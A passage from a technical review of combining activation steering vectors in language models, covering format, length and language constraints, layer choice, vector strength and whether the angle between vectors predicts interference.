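Radevski and colleagues count 15 constraints, although this list adds up to 17. None of them requires or bans specific words, so the test covers format and length but not keywords.

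They took questions from a public set of dialogues and used a larger Qwen model to remove any constraints already in them. For the vector baseline, they followed Contrastive Activation Addition, a standard steering method. They collected positive and negative examples for each constraint and took the average difference between their last-token activations at layer 10. To impose several constraints, they used the simplest form of same-layer sum, multiplying each vector by 3.0 and adding the total to the residual stream at layer 10 during generation.

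They compare it with instructions appended to the question, such as "Answer in German. Use 70-90 words." This baseline uses no steering vectors, but their results table credits it to Stolfo and colleagues, so a reader could mistake it for a test of those researchers' vectors.

| Joint success in Qwen3-8B | Two constraints, "seen" | Two constraints, "unseen" | Three constraints, "seen" | Three constraints, "unseen" |
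|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |

"Seen" and "unseen" refer to the training of the learned tokens. An "unseen" combination includes at least one of the four constraints that the researchers held out: German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences. The summed vectors and the written instructions involved no training on combinations, so for them the two columns only compare easier constraints with harder ones.

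The results with written instructions also show that the test was not easy. Changing the order of three instructions changed joint success by an average of 15 or 18 points, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. With written instructions, every model from another family did worse than Qwen3-8B on the "unseen" combinations. The weakest, Gemma 3 4B, met two constraints at once 39.9% of the time and three at once 21.1% of the time.

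Radevski and colleagues rated the quality of only those answers that met every constraint. With summed vectors, these answers averaged 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 4.9 with written instructions, so even the few apparent successes were nearly useless. A success rate of 1.6% leaves about 16 rated answers per thousand, and 0.1% leaves one. The ratings came from a larger Qwen model, which was told to assume that each answer had followed its instructions and to judge only how good it was otherwise. Some of the successes may have been accidents, since a string of repeated lowercase fragments can satisfy a casing rule and a word limit without answering anything. Failed answers weren't rated, but the researchers also report that summing vectors produced broken outputs.

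### Weak vectors, strong vectors or a bad combination?

A joint success rate of 1.6% has at least three possible causes. The vectors may have been too weak to impose even one constraint, or so strong that each one broke the text by itself. Or each may have worked alone and failed only when added to the others, which would be interference. Distinguishing these causes requires results for each vector alone, which Radevski and colleagues do not report. Their table of single-constraint results covers written instructions, learned tokens and the two together, but omits the activation vectors.

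Single-constraint scores are available for written instructions, so we can check whether combining them causes extra failures. Qwen3-8B followed a single written instruction from the "seen" constraints 94.8% of the time. If instructions succeeded independently, it would follow two at once about 90% of the time (0.948²) and three about 85%. The measured rates were 90.7% and 83.7%, so combining these instructions caused little or no loss beyond what independence predicts.

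The held-out constraints did worse. A single one succeeded 81.6% of the time, so three of them would all succeed about 54% of the time if they were independent. Combinations that mix the groups should do better than that, yet the measured average was only 54.0%. The comparison is rough because it multiplies averages over different constraints, but it suggests that some of these instructions clash, as title case does with German.

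Each vector's success rate on its own can only be inferred from the joint rate of 1.6%. If the two constraints succeeded independently and equally often, each vector would succeed about 13% of the time, since 0.13² is about 0.017. Two vectors with that individual success rate would produce the reported result without any interference. That rate is well below the 30% average for format vectors in the tests by Stolfo and colleagues, but some of the constraints in those tests are easy to meet by chance, unlike answering in French or entirely in lowercase.

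If a vector is too weak, the model keeps its usual behaviour, so the output should be fluent English that ignores the constraints. Qwen3-8B instead produced broken text, which suggests oversteering. It is unclear whether one vector was enough to cause it.

Radevski and colleagues chose the multiplier of 3.0 for its performance on single constraints in a small validation set, which suggests that individual vectors had at least some useful effect at that strength. The evidence is weak, though, because they report neither the validation scores nor the other values they tried, so 3.0 may only have been the best of several poor options. They also mention no check on text quality at this step.

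As a baseline in the same experiment, the researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each constraint and merged the adapters. The merged adapters met two "seen" constraints 81.5% of the time and two "unseen" ones 44.8% of the time. Controls made separately for these constraints can therefore work together in Qwen3-8B, at least to a degree.

LM-Steer, the other baseline, applies a learned matrix to the model's state just before the output and combines constraints by adding the matrices' components. It reached 18.1% and 13.4% for two constraints, with a quality rating of 1.3. Radevski and colleagues attribute these results to the method's design, which suits loose preferences such as sentiment better than exact word counts. This might also explain some of the activation vectors' failure.

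### How the two tests differ

| | Stolfo and colleagues | Radevski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-3 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
| Constraints combined | format with brevity; lowercase with a banned word | language, word range, casing and sentence count |
| Number at once | two | two or three |
| Examples behind each vector | prompts with and without the instruction | positive and negative examples, not described further |
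| Scaling | length 1, then multiplied by c | average difference, with no rescaling described |
| Strength | target-projection rule for format, set by hand for brevity, rule plus search for banned words | 3.0 for every vector |
| Layer | chosen for each instruction | layer 10 for all |
| Screening | perplexity check for format and keywords; format vectors that don't help are dropped | none described |
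| Prompts | with and without written instructions | without written instructions |
| Comparison | unsteered model | other methods |
| Score | each constraint separately | all constraints together |
| Longest answer | 2,048 tokens, or 1,024 for keywords | 256 tokens |

The different scores account for part of the gap. Stolfo and colleagues measure whether steering beats no steering on each constraint, while Radevski and colleagues measure how often an answer meets all the constraints at once. Both results could hold for the same set of vectors. If unsteered answers met a pair of constraints 0.1% of the time, then 1.6% would be a large relative improvement but still useless in practice. However, a stricter score can't explain why the text became incoherent.

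Strength is the most likely reason for that. The multiplier of 3.0 in the Qwen test is not necessarily weaker than the c = 20 that the Phi-3 tests used for brevity, because the two numbers are on different scales. In the Phi-3 tests, c multiplies a vector of length 1, while the Qwen multiplier applies to the average difference v, which already has the length of the shift that the constraint causes in that model.

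For a typical state without the instruction, the target-projection rule sets c to about ‖v‖, the length of v, because the average projection on prompts with the instruction exceeds the average on prompts without it by exactly ‖v‖. This is equivalent to a multiplier of 1, so a multiplier of 3.0 pushes the state three times as far. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each multiplied by 3.0, give a total push of about 4.2‖v‖, and three give about 5.2‖v‖. If the vectors point partly the same way, the push is larger. A fixed multiplier also doesn't adjust for tokens that are already near the target, as the rule does.

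Stolfo and colleagues also went beyond the rule for keywords, but not this far. At layer 28 of Phi-3, the rule gave an average strength of about 52, and they searched values from 40 to 100, so their largest candidate was less than twice the rule's value. They also rejected any setting that produced even one output with suspiciously low perplexity. The comparison is inexact because the models and layers differ and the Qwen vectors may come from another kind of example. It still suggests that, relative to the rule, each vector in the Qwen test was stronger than any the Phi-3 keyword search allowed, even before the researchers added a second one.

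Using layer 10 for every constraint in the Qwen3-8B test may have made things worse. Stolfo and colleagues selected layers separately in four models, and three of their languages (German, Italian and Portuguese) also appear in the Qwen test. On bare requests, the best layers for these three languages were between 15 and 20 in every model, and those for lowercase were between 17 and 22. The brevity vector did well earlier, at layer 12 in Phi-3 and layer 16 in Gemma 2 9B. Layer numbers don't carry over exactly between models, so layer 10 could be a good choice in Qwen3-8B, but it was probably a poor choice for some of the vectors.

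Length constraints pose a separate difficulty. A brevity vector only has to make the answer shorter, and its strength determines by how much. In one example from Stolfo and colleagues, Phi-3 described a film plot in 324 words without steering, 81 words at strength c = 20 and 23 words at c = 40. None of these answers falls in a range of 50–70 words, though some strength between 20 and 40 might produce one that does. Radevski and colleagues instead made a separate vector for each word range and used the same multiplier for all of them, so whether the model stops after 60 words or 80 has to depend on the vector's direction alone.

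A length vector probably does not encode an exact sentence count. When Stolfo and colleagues plotted individual difference vectors for exact sentence counts, those for three or more sentences gathered at one end of the plot and those for concise answers at the other. Vectors for four and five sentences may therefore be nearly interchangeable. Their exact-length vectors improved compliance in most cases, but the prompt also stated the number. In the Qwen test, the number had to come from the vector alone. Some combinations may have failed because one of their vectors would not have worked even on its own.

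The choice of examples could also matter. Radevski and colleagues do not specify whether their positive and negative examples were prompts with and without an instruction, or answers that did and didn't comply with one. If they were answers, the last token would come from the end of an answer, and the vector might represent how a compliant answer ends more than how to write one.

Qwen3-8B itself seems a less likely cause. It follows the same constraints well as written instructions, and the merged adapters show that changing its internal processing can also make it comply. It could be more sensitive than Phi-3 to steering at an early layer, but neither test measured that.

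The Qwen result is therefore good evidence against using the same layer and the same large multiplier for every vector, regardless of what else is in the sum. It doesn't show that well-chosen instruction vectors cancel one another. Testing that would require running each of these vectors alone at 3.0, then rerunning the pairs at lower strengths. If single vectors produced broken text, combining them would not be the cause of the failure. If they worked alone and the pairs recovered at a lower strength, the likely cause would be the total steering strength.

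## Does the angle between two vectors predict interference?

Predicting interference from the angle between two vectors would be useful because the angle is easy to compute, while testing a combination means generating and checking many answers. Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are close to a right angle, but the evidence so far supports a weaker claim. Among behavioural traits, vectors that overlap more usually interfere with each other more, though vectors at nearly right angles can interfere too. For pairs of format or keyword constraints, there is hardly any evidence either way.

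### Three sources of conflict

Some instructions contradict each other. An answer that contains any letters can't be both all capitals and all lowercase, so the model almost never satisfies both instructions, whatever the angle between their vectors. Changing the vectors' strengths only changes which instruction the model follows.

Other pairs of instructions can both be met, but following one makes the other harder to follow. A model told to write one sentence and use exactly six bullet points could spread the sentence over the bullets, but bullets normally hold separate points, so steering towards six of them tends to produce more than one sentence. This would happen even if the two vectors were exactly perpendicular.

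Finally, the vectors may overlap even though the instructions are compatible. Lowercase text can be as short as any other text, but in the invented example with a cosine of −0.45, the brevity vector's cross-term cancelled the lowercase vector. Better vectors or strengths could be expected to remove only this kind of conflict, because it is the only kind that is purely geometric.

The cosine alone doesn't distinguish these cases. An instruction to include the word "fish" contradicts an instruction to avoid it, but both vectors contain the effect of mentioning fish. If that effect is large, as the result for "fish" from Stolfo and colleagues suggests, the two vectors will point in similar directions.

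Vectors can also overlap because the instructions themselves are hard to satisfy together. Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, at layer 14 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They define an expert answer as one with technical vocabulary, references to research and nuanced analysis, all of which add length. The two vectors may point in partly opposite directions because expert answers tend to be long. If so, making the vectors perpendicular would not make it easier to write an answer that is both expert and short.

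Putting the written instructions in the prompt is a rough way to check whether steering causes a failure. If the model can't follow both instructions even then, the problem probably lies in the instructions or in the model's ability. If it follows them in the prompt but fails with vectors, the steering is at fault, but the cause could be the wrong layer or strength rather than overlap between the vectors.

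### Output language and brevity

The conjecture comes from Kang and colleagues' study of four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. They combined a vector for conciseness with a vector for one of nine languages, such as German, Arabic or Korean. They added the vectors directly, without training anything.

They made the conciseness vector from 540 IFEval prompts by removing the constraints, then comparing each prompt with and without a phrase such as "Be concise". To make each language vector, they took 260 examples from FLORES, a machine translation dataset, and subtracted the average activation for English text from the average for that language. The language vectors reflect the language of the input rather than a request to answer in it, so only the conciseness vector is strictly an instruction steering vector.

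They scaled each vector to length 1 and tried it alone at four layers and five strengths, using 70 English questions. Language steering worked best at the earliest of the four layers and almost never at the latest. Conciseness generally worked best at the second. They then used these settings for the combined runs without searching again:

| Model | Language vector | Conciseness vector |
|---|---|---|
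| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 6, strength 4 | layer 14, strength 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | layer 16, strength 4 | layer 36, strength 8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | layer 10, strength 40 | layer 22, strength 60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | layer 12, strength 80 | layer 28, strength 80 |

The strengths for Qwen are about ten times larger because the original vectors in those models were much longer. Three of the eight settings use the highest strength on the grid, which was 8 for Llama and 80 for Qwen, so the best value may be higher. The researchers chose the settings and tested the combinations on the same 70 questions, which may make the results look slightly better than they would on new questions. The written instructions had a similar advantage because the researchers tried three phrasings of each and kept the best.

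An answer counted as in the right language if an automatic classifier gave that language a probability above 95%. Another model, Qwen3-8B, rated whether the answer was relevant and coherent. The overall score was a harmonic mean that also included conciseness.

The combined vectors' average scores were generally below those of the written instructions, and results varied widely between languages in all four models. Qwen2.5 14B did best, with high scores for most languages, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst. Kang and colleagues conclude that plain addition can steer both attributes at once. This is fair if it means only that many answers became shorter and changed language.

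One of their examples of success has substantial flaws that the score doesn't measure. The question asked how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. With both vectors, Llama 3.1 8B answered that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in German, but it contains grammatical errors and doesn't mention herd immunity.

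### What the angles looked like

Kang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the average language vector and the conciseness vector at each depth. It was close to zero in all four models, except in the late layers, where it was slightly positive. They argue that nearly perpendicular vectors can be added without one overwriting the other, and that the overlap in the late layers might explain the uneven results for language and conciseness.

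They suggest that the cosine between two vectors may be a good predictor of whether the vectors combine well, and that a right angle may be a prerequisite. These claims need different evidence. The second would be wrong if strongly overlapping vectors combined well, and neither implies that a right angle is enough. Their comparison includes a third vector, for refusal behaviour, which was more consistently perpendicular to the language vectors and combined with them more successfully. However, the comparison covers very few pairs of attributes, which differ in much more than their angle.

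The cosines also cover a very narrow range, which makes it hard to test whether the angle matters. A better test would include pairs with cosines of, say, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, but the study has none outside the language vectors. Those had cosines of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 with one another in the early layers, but two of them can't usefully be combined, since an answer can't be entirely in both German and Korean.

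Some of the similarity between the language vectors comes from how the researchers made them. Each is the average for one language minus the same average for English. If the averages for English, German and Korean were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from English to German and from English to Korean would then meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.5 even though German was no more like Korean than like English.

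Instruction steering vectors could share a component for a similar reason. The prompt with the instruction is always longer than the bare prompt and always contains a demand about how to answer. Averaging over many requests doesn't remove these differences. The vectors for two otherwise unrelated instructions might therefore have a positive cosine, and adding both would add the shared component twice.

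### How small is a small cosine?

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions should have a cosine near zero. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a baseline for random directions in d dimensions, whose cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016 to 0.020, so even a cosine of 0.05 is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

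Such a cosine can still be too small to matter. With the strengths used for Llama 3.1 8B, and with both vectors at the same layer, a cosine of 0.05 would change the shift along the language direction from 4 to 4.3 and along the conciseness direction from 6 to 6.2. Changes this small seem unlikely to explain a large drop in performance. If two such vectors interfere badly, the later layers are a more likely cause.

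Noise can also hide an overlap between two vectors. An average over few prompts contains random error, and errors in unrelated directions usually pull the cosine towards zero. This could affect the keyword vectors that Stolfo and colleagues made from only 20 requests each.

Research on emotional speech offers a way to check for this. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied a speech model and computed each emotion vector twice, from two separate groups of speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of only 0.65 with each other, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so anger was barely more similar to itself across speakers than it was to surprise. Sadness was much more distinct, with a cosine between its own two vectors that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. This margin, measured before any audio was generated, separated the emotions that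 steering could produce from those it couldn't.

About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using the same speakers for every emotion. The same problem could arise when researchers make two instruction vectors from the same base requests. Making each vector twice, from separate sets of requests, would show how much of the cosine similarity comes from the instructions.

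### The language-by-language check

Kang and colleagues test their conjecture more directly in an appendix. For each language, they compare steering for language alone with the combined runs, and check whether the score falls further when the cosine between the two vectors is further from zero. They report that it tends to, but call the relationship imperfect and the support preliminary. They give no correlation or statistical test, and the one example they describe in detail does not involve conciseness.

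Even with perfect data, this comparison would be flawed because the two scores measure different things. The score for language alone is the harmonic mean of language and relevance, while the score for the pair also includes conciseness. If language and relevance both stay at 0.9 when the conciseness vector is added, and conciseness is 0.6, the overall score falls from 0.90 to 0.77 without any interference with language or relevance. Measuring interference requires comparing the language score with and without the conciseness vector, and the conciseness score with and without the language vector.

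Differences in token count between languages could also produce the reported relationship without any interference, because the conciseness score is based on length in tokens. Suppose the unsteered answer is in English and has 400 tokens. A short English version of 100 tokens scores 0.75. If another language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, the same short answer in that language has 200 tokens and scores 0.5.

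Kang and colleagues found that the late-layer cosine between the language and conciseness vectors was higher for languages that need more tokens. They suggest that this difference may partly reflect sequence length rather than shared behaviour. This is plausible because of how they made the vectors. Adding a request to be brief lengthens the prompt, and so does writing a sentence in a language that needs more tokens. Both vectors may therefore partly reflect a longer input. Languages that need more tokens would then have both a higher cosine and a lower conciseness score, even if the two vectors didn't affect each other. Comparing each answer with an unshortened answer in the same language would remove most of this problem.

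The appendix also groups cosines only by their distance from zero, which mixes two cases. The cross-term should strengthen both effects when the cosine is positive and weaken both when it is negative. With a positive cosine, the cross-term could still do harm by steering too strongly, but relevance and coherence should then suffer most.

### Angles between vectors at different layers

Even if accurate, the reported cosine would not directly measure how these vectors interact, because it compares versions of them taken from the same layer, while the researchers added them at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

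By layer 14, the effect of the language vector is no longer just the vector itself, because layers 7 to 14 have responded to it and added their own changes. One can measure the result by running the model on the same text with and without the language vector and subtracting the two states at layer 14:

d = h₁₄(with the language vector) − h₁₄(without it)

The cosine between d and the conciseness vector would show how far the language steering had already moved the model along the conciseness direction. It could differ from the published cosine in size and even sign. It would also vary between questions and tokens, so it would need to be averaged over many of both.

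A simpler option is to compare the layer-6 language vector with the layer-14 conciseness vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* treats such comparisons as valid because every layer adds to the same residual stream. This is reasonable for the vector originally added at layer 6, but it leaves out what the layers in between contribute.

Kang and colleagues explain the uneven results by a slight overlap in late layers, but both injection layers are in the first half of the network in all four models. The overlap is therefore not at the layers where the vectors were added, though it might still matter because the effects of both vectors reach the late layers.

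The angle between two vectors also depends on the layer, so a cosine is informative only together with the layer it comes from. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. They conclude that choosing a single layer only determines which pattern of interference applies and does not eliminate interference.

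### Evidence from behavioural traits

Pairs of traits cover a much wider range of angles, although none of these results are about verifiable instructions. Ogasawara and colleagues tested seven pairs made from five traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, adding both vectors at the same layer. The table gives each trait's sensitivity to a second trait under ordinary addition, with the cosine in brackets. Lower sensitivity means that the first trait's score changes less when the second trait's strength changes. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction.

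| Trait measured | Second trait: power | Coordination | Corrigibility | Wealth | Short-sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | – | 2.17 (0.87) | 2.08 (0.75) | 1.46 (0.73) | – |
| Coordination | 1.24 (0.87) | – | 1.41 (0.81) | 0.83 (0.62) | – |
| Corrigibility | 2.14 (0.75) | 2.22 (0.81) | – | 1.29 (0.30) | – |
| Wealth-seeking | 0.78 (0.73) | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.30) | – | 0.57 (0.03) |
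| Short-sightedness | – | – | – | 0.32 (0.03) | – |

Within each row, a higher cosine goes with a higher sensitivity, except for coordination, which is more sensitive to corrigibility than to power even though its cosine with corrigibility is slightly lower. Across pairs, the average of the two sensitivities has a correlation of about 0.8 with the cosine. This is fairly strong, but it comes from only seven pairs, and the pairs share traits.

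The cosine still leaves a lot of the interference unexplained. It is the same in both directions, but steering coordination changes the power score by 2.17, while steering power changes the coordination score by only 1.24. Part of that difference probably arises because some traits' scores move more than others under any steering. The wealth row avoids this problem because it measures the same trait each time. In that row, the cosine drops from 0.73 to 0.03, but the sensitivity falls only from 0.78 to 0.57, so almost three quarters of it remains when the vectors barely overlap.

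Sensitivity also differs from strict interference because it includes any effect the second vector would have on the score by itself. The cross-term predicts this kind of side effect, so the table is better evidence that the angle predicts side effects than that it predicts whether the effects of two vectors add.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives clearer evidence that nearly orthogonal vectors can still interfere. It made vectors for five traits: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The highest cosine between any two was 0.086, but steering for one trait still affected others. The paper's explanation is that different changes to the activations led to the same general shift in how independently the model acted. If this is right, the vectors' effects converge in later layers, which a cosine at the injection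 layer doesn't measure.

Evidence that vectors don't need to be perpendicular is more limited. *PERSONA* (2026) found that some personality vectors were correlated, but reports that one could still add and subtract them. This still had side effects, but they were predictable, which makes them easier to correct for. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also found correlated vectors, and forcing them to be strictly perpendicular made steering substantially less effective. The proposed reason is that some traits rely on shared meaning, so removing the overlap removes part of what makes each vector work.

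Results for tone vectors also don't support a simple rule that the angle predicts interference. At layer 14, the concise and expert vectors had a cosine of −0.45, while the casual and empathetic vectors had a cosine of 0.46. According to the conjecture, both pairs should be difficult to combine, the first because the vectors cancel and the second because they amplify each other. Ghasemi and colleagues tested six simple ways of combining steering edits on the concise and expert pair, using rotations of the activations instead of addition. Three of them slightly improved both tones. For empathy and sycophancy, whose vectors were less opposed, the same six methods left sycophancy almost unchanged. The more strongly opposed pair therefore did no worse, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, because sycophancy may simply be hard to increase in that model.

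The angle also doesn't reflect the vectors' lengths. At layer 7 of the same 3-billion-parameter model, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest personality vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. This ratio fell to 1.4 by layer 14 and rose to 1.6 by layer 21, and the longest vector was not the same one at every layer. The tone vectors were closer to each other in length. When two unscaled vectors have a cosine of 0.46 and one is 2.8 times as long as the other, adding the longer vector moves the state about 1.3 times as far in the shorter one's direction as adding the shorter vector does. With vectors of equal length, the figure is 0.46. Kang and colleagues found a similar imbalance between language and conciseness vectors. The language vectors grew much longer in later layers, while the conciseness vectors stayed comparatively short. They avoided the direct effect of this imbalance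 by scaling every vector to length 1.

With more than two vectors, predicting interference requires a way to summarise several angles. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) studied a related problem, predicting when a model makes mistakes on inputs that combine several concepts. Most measures of similarity between the concepts' directions predicted errors in most settings. The most stable measure was cumulative coherence, which sums a direction's overlaps with the others rather than taking the largest or the average. This suggests that many small overlaps can matter together, though the errors in this study came from the inputs rather than from steering.

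### What is known about format instructions

The conjecture would be most useful for instructions such as "all capitals", "no commas" and "valid JSON", because there are many possible combinations to screen. Stolfo and colleagues come closest to mapping these directions. They plotted the activation differences for individual prompts at layer 20 of Phi-3 using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close.

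The differences for lowercase, no commas, JSON, quotation marks and a bracketed title formed separate clusters. Those for writing everything in capitals and for using at least a few capitalised words lay close together. The differences for a set closing phrase and for a fixed list of answers were scattered, which fits the poor results of steering with their averaged vectors.

The two capitalisation instructions are close together in the plot, which suggests that their vectors overlap, but the plot can't show by how much. t-SNE distorts distances between clusters and does not preserve angles, so vectors in well-separated clusters need not be perpendicular. Readers also can't tell from the plot whether two instructions contradict each other or are merely different. The lowercase instruction and the instruction to avoid commas each have their own cluster, although only the first conflicts with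 writing in capitals.

In this case an overlap might help, since a long enough answer in all capitals contains several capitalised words. The vector for full capitals could satisfy both instructions alone, and adding the other might only increase the risk of oversteering. But if someone wants a few capitalised words in otherwise normal text, any push towards full capitals is unwanted. Whether an overlap is harmful depends on which texts satisfy the request, and the angle doesn't measure that.

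Even if the plot preserved angles, it would not show whether they predict interference. On prompts without written instructions, the best injection layer in Phi-3 was 28 for full capitals and 18 for a few capitalised words, so layer 20 was not the best layer for either.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) tests combined personality traits more directly, by extracting a vector for the combination itself and measuring how much of it the single-trait vectors explain, rather than assuming that they add up to it. The same method could be applied to instructions by comparing prompts that ask for both lowercase and brevity with the same prompts without either request. If the resulting vector differed greatly from every weighted sum of the two separate instruction vectors, adding those two would miss part of what the joint instruction does, even if they were exactly perpendicular.

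## Does it matter at which layers the vectors are added?

The practice of adding each steering vector at its own layer is based largely on an experiment with behavioural traits in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024). In that experiment, merging the vectors into one mostly failed, while injecting them at different layers worked better. The choice of layer clearly matters for a single vector, but it is less clear that separating vectors helps in itself, because the available comparisons also change the strength of the vectors or how well each layer suits them.

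### Five traits in Llama 2

Van der Weij and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat for agreeableness, opposition to immigration, short-sightedness, political sycophancy and wealth-seeking, none of which is a verifiable instruction. They asked the model questions with two possible answers and measured how often its answer fitted the trait. To make each vector, they took about 500 questions, ran each one once with the fitting answer appended and once with the other answer, and averaged the difference in last-token activations.

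In initial tests of each vector alone at eight layers spread through the network, layers 10 and 15 worked best. At layer 15, four traits responded to both adding and subtracting their vectors, but sycophancy barely responded.

They then merged all five vectors in eight ways. They took either the sum or the mean, with or without scaling each vector by the strength that had worked best for it individually, and either added or subtracted the result. At layer 15, only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction, and one of the subtracted versions increased it instead of reducing it. Opposition to immigration generally moved in the wrong direction, and no merged vector substantially changed wealth-seeking. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

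The wealth-seeking result is good evidence that the vectors interfere with each other. One of the merged vectors was the sum of all five at their individual strengths, so it contained the wealth vector at the same strength and layer that had worked when that vector was used alone. The other four vectors must have removed most of its effect. The merged vectors made by averaging have a simpler problem, because averaging divides each vector's strength by five.

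To test separate layers, the researchers added the vector for short-sightedness at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each vector was added alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less reliable, and agreeableness moved in the wrong direction at low strengths. When every vector was multiplied by 1 or −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

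This contrast is why Stolfo and colleagues used separate layers, but Van der Weij and colleagues did not test the two arrangements equally. They tried 81 multipliers between −2 and 2 with separate layers, but ran each merged vector at only one strength per layer. At a lower strength, the summed vector might not have made the model repeat one answer. They also assigned the traits to consecutive layers, and their earlier search had not included layers 11 to 14, so giving each vector its best layer doesn't explain the better result with separate layers.

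### Best layers for format, length and keywords

Verifiable constraints differ more in their best layers. In Phi-3, Stolfo and colleagues added vectors for required words at layer 24, between the layers for brevity (12) and banned words (28). In Gemma 2 2B, they used layers 24 and 22 for required and banned words. The best layers for format instructions varied both between models and with whether the prompt also contained the instruction:

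| Format instruction | Phi-3, bare request | Phi-3, instruction written | Gemma 2 2B, bare request | Mistral 7B, bare request | Gemma 2 9B, bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 18 | 30 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| All capitals | 28 | 22 | 11 | 28 | 28 |
| No commas | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Bullet points | 20 | 16 | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Highlighted text | 26 | 18 | 5 | 24 | 12 |
| Quotation marks | 26 | 24 | 11 | none | 34 |
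| JSON | none | 6 | none | 16 | none |
| *Layers in the model* | *32* | *32* | *26* | *32* | *42* |

"None" means that no tested layer improved on the unsteered model. Some of the variation comes from the models' different depths. On bare requests, lowercase worked best 52% to 65% of the way through all four models. The best layer for bullet points ranged from 19% to 75% of the way through, so knowing a good layer in one model doesn't always help find one in another.

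These layers are also less certain than they look in the table. With only eight validation prompts per format instruction, a single answer could change which layer won. Ties went to the earliest layer, which may explain some of the low layer numbers but can't explain the move from layer 18 to layer 30 for lowercase in Phi-3. Steering at every earlier layer tested must have either produced at least one fewer compliant answer or failed the check for repetitive text. For keywords, the search covered only layers 24, 26 and 28 in Phi-3, and 22 and 24 in Gemma 2 2B, so an earlier layer might have worked just as well.

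Vectors that ban words work at late layers, plausibly because lowering the logit of one word takes little further processing. Vectors for brevity work at early layers, perhaps because a short answer requires the model to choose different content and stop sooner, which probably involves more layers. Even so, the best layer is hard to predict from the type of constraint, because it differs greatly between models for simple formats such as bullet points.

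If two vectors have different best layers, adding both at the same layer makes at least one of them less effective, as may have happened with layer 10 in Qwen3-8B. But a shared layer can work if it suits both vectors. In a three-way test by Kang and colleagues, the conciseness vector shared a layer with a vector for suppressing refusals, and the combination still scored higher than written instructions.

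### A forward pass with two vectors

Suppose that Phi-3 receives a bare request, with the brevity vector at layer 12 and the lowercase vector at layer 18. The brevity vector u₁ has a fixed strength of 20, and the target-projection rule sets the strength of the lowercase vector u₂. Up to layer 12, the first forward pass is the same as without steering. The model then adds 20 · u₁ to the residual stream, and layers 13 to 18 compute their outputs from the changed state. Just before the lowercase vector arrives, the state is:

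h₁₈(with brevity) = h₁₈ + 20 · u₁ + Δ

Here h₁₈ is the state without steering, and Δ is the total change in the outputs of layers 13 to 18. The original push is still in the residual stream, unless Δ happens to cancel it. The projection on the lowercase direction is therefore:

h₁₈ · u₂ + 20 · (u₁ · u₂) + Δ · u₂

In an invented example, the unsteered projection is 30 and the target is 50, so the lowercase vector alone would need a strength of 20. Adding the other vector first, which has a cosine of −0.1 with the lowercase vector, lowers the projection by 2. The layers in between lower it by another 6, to 22. The rule uses this value, so it raises the strength to 28 to reach 50. A fixed strength of 20 would reach only 42.

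The rule corrects for both the cross-term and the response of the layers in between, without requiring an estimate of either one's size. However, it restores only the projection on u₂. If the brevity vector has changed some other part of the state that later layers use to write in lowercase, the rule can't detect or repair that change.

The correction can also interfere with brevity. If the lowercase vector partly opposes the direction that later layers use for brevity, adding 28 units of it weakens brevity more than adding 20. Layers 19 to 32 then process a state that contains both vectors, and they may respond to the brevity signal differently than they would without the lowercase vector.

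The lowercase vector, added at layer 18, can also affect earlier layers through the generated text, because each new token becomes part of the input and passes through every layer. For example, if the lowercase vector leads the model to open with a casual phrase, the brevity vector at layer 12 acts on a different state when the model generates the next token. The lowercase vector can also affect later tokens through attention to the steered states of earlier ones, but only in layers after the injection.

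Van der Weij and colleagues expected vectors at different layers to interfere with each other, but concluded that this did not substantially reduce the steering effect. They scored only a single token, such as "A" or "B", so their test could not capture the effect of tokens already written. Their conclusion may not hold for a response of several hundred tokens, where a small change in the opening words can affect everything after it.

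Separating the vectors therefore lets the first one act alone for some layers. In this example, layers 13 to 18 process the brevity vector without the lowercase vector present. From layer 19 on, both vectors are in the residual stream, much as if they had been added at the same layer. The separation is very slight when the layers are consecutive, as in the five-trait experiment. There, the residual stream contained all five vectors by layer 15, only four layers after the first was added.

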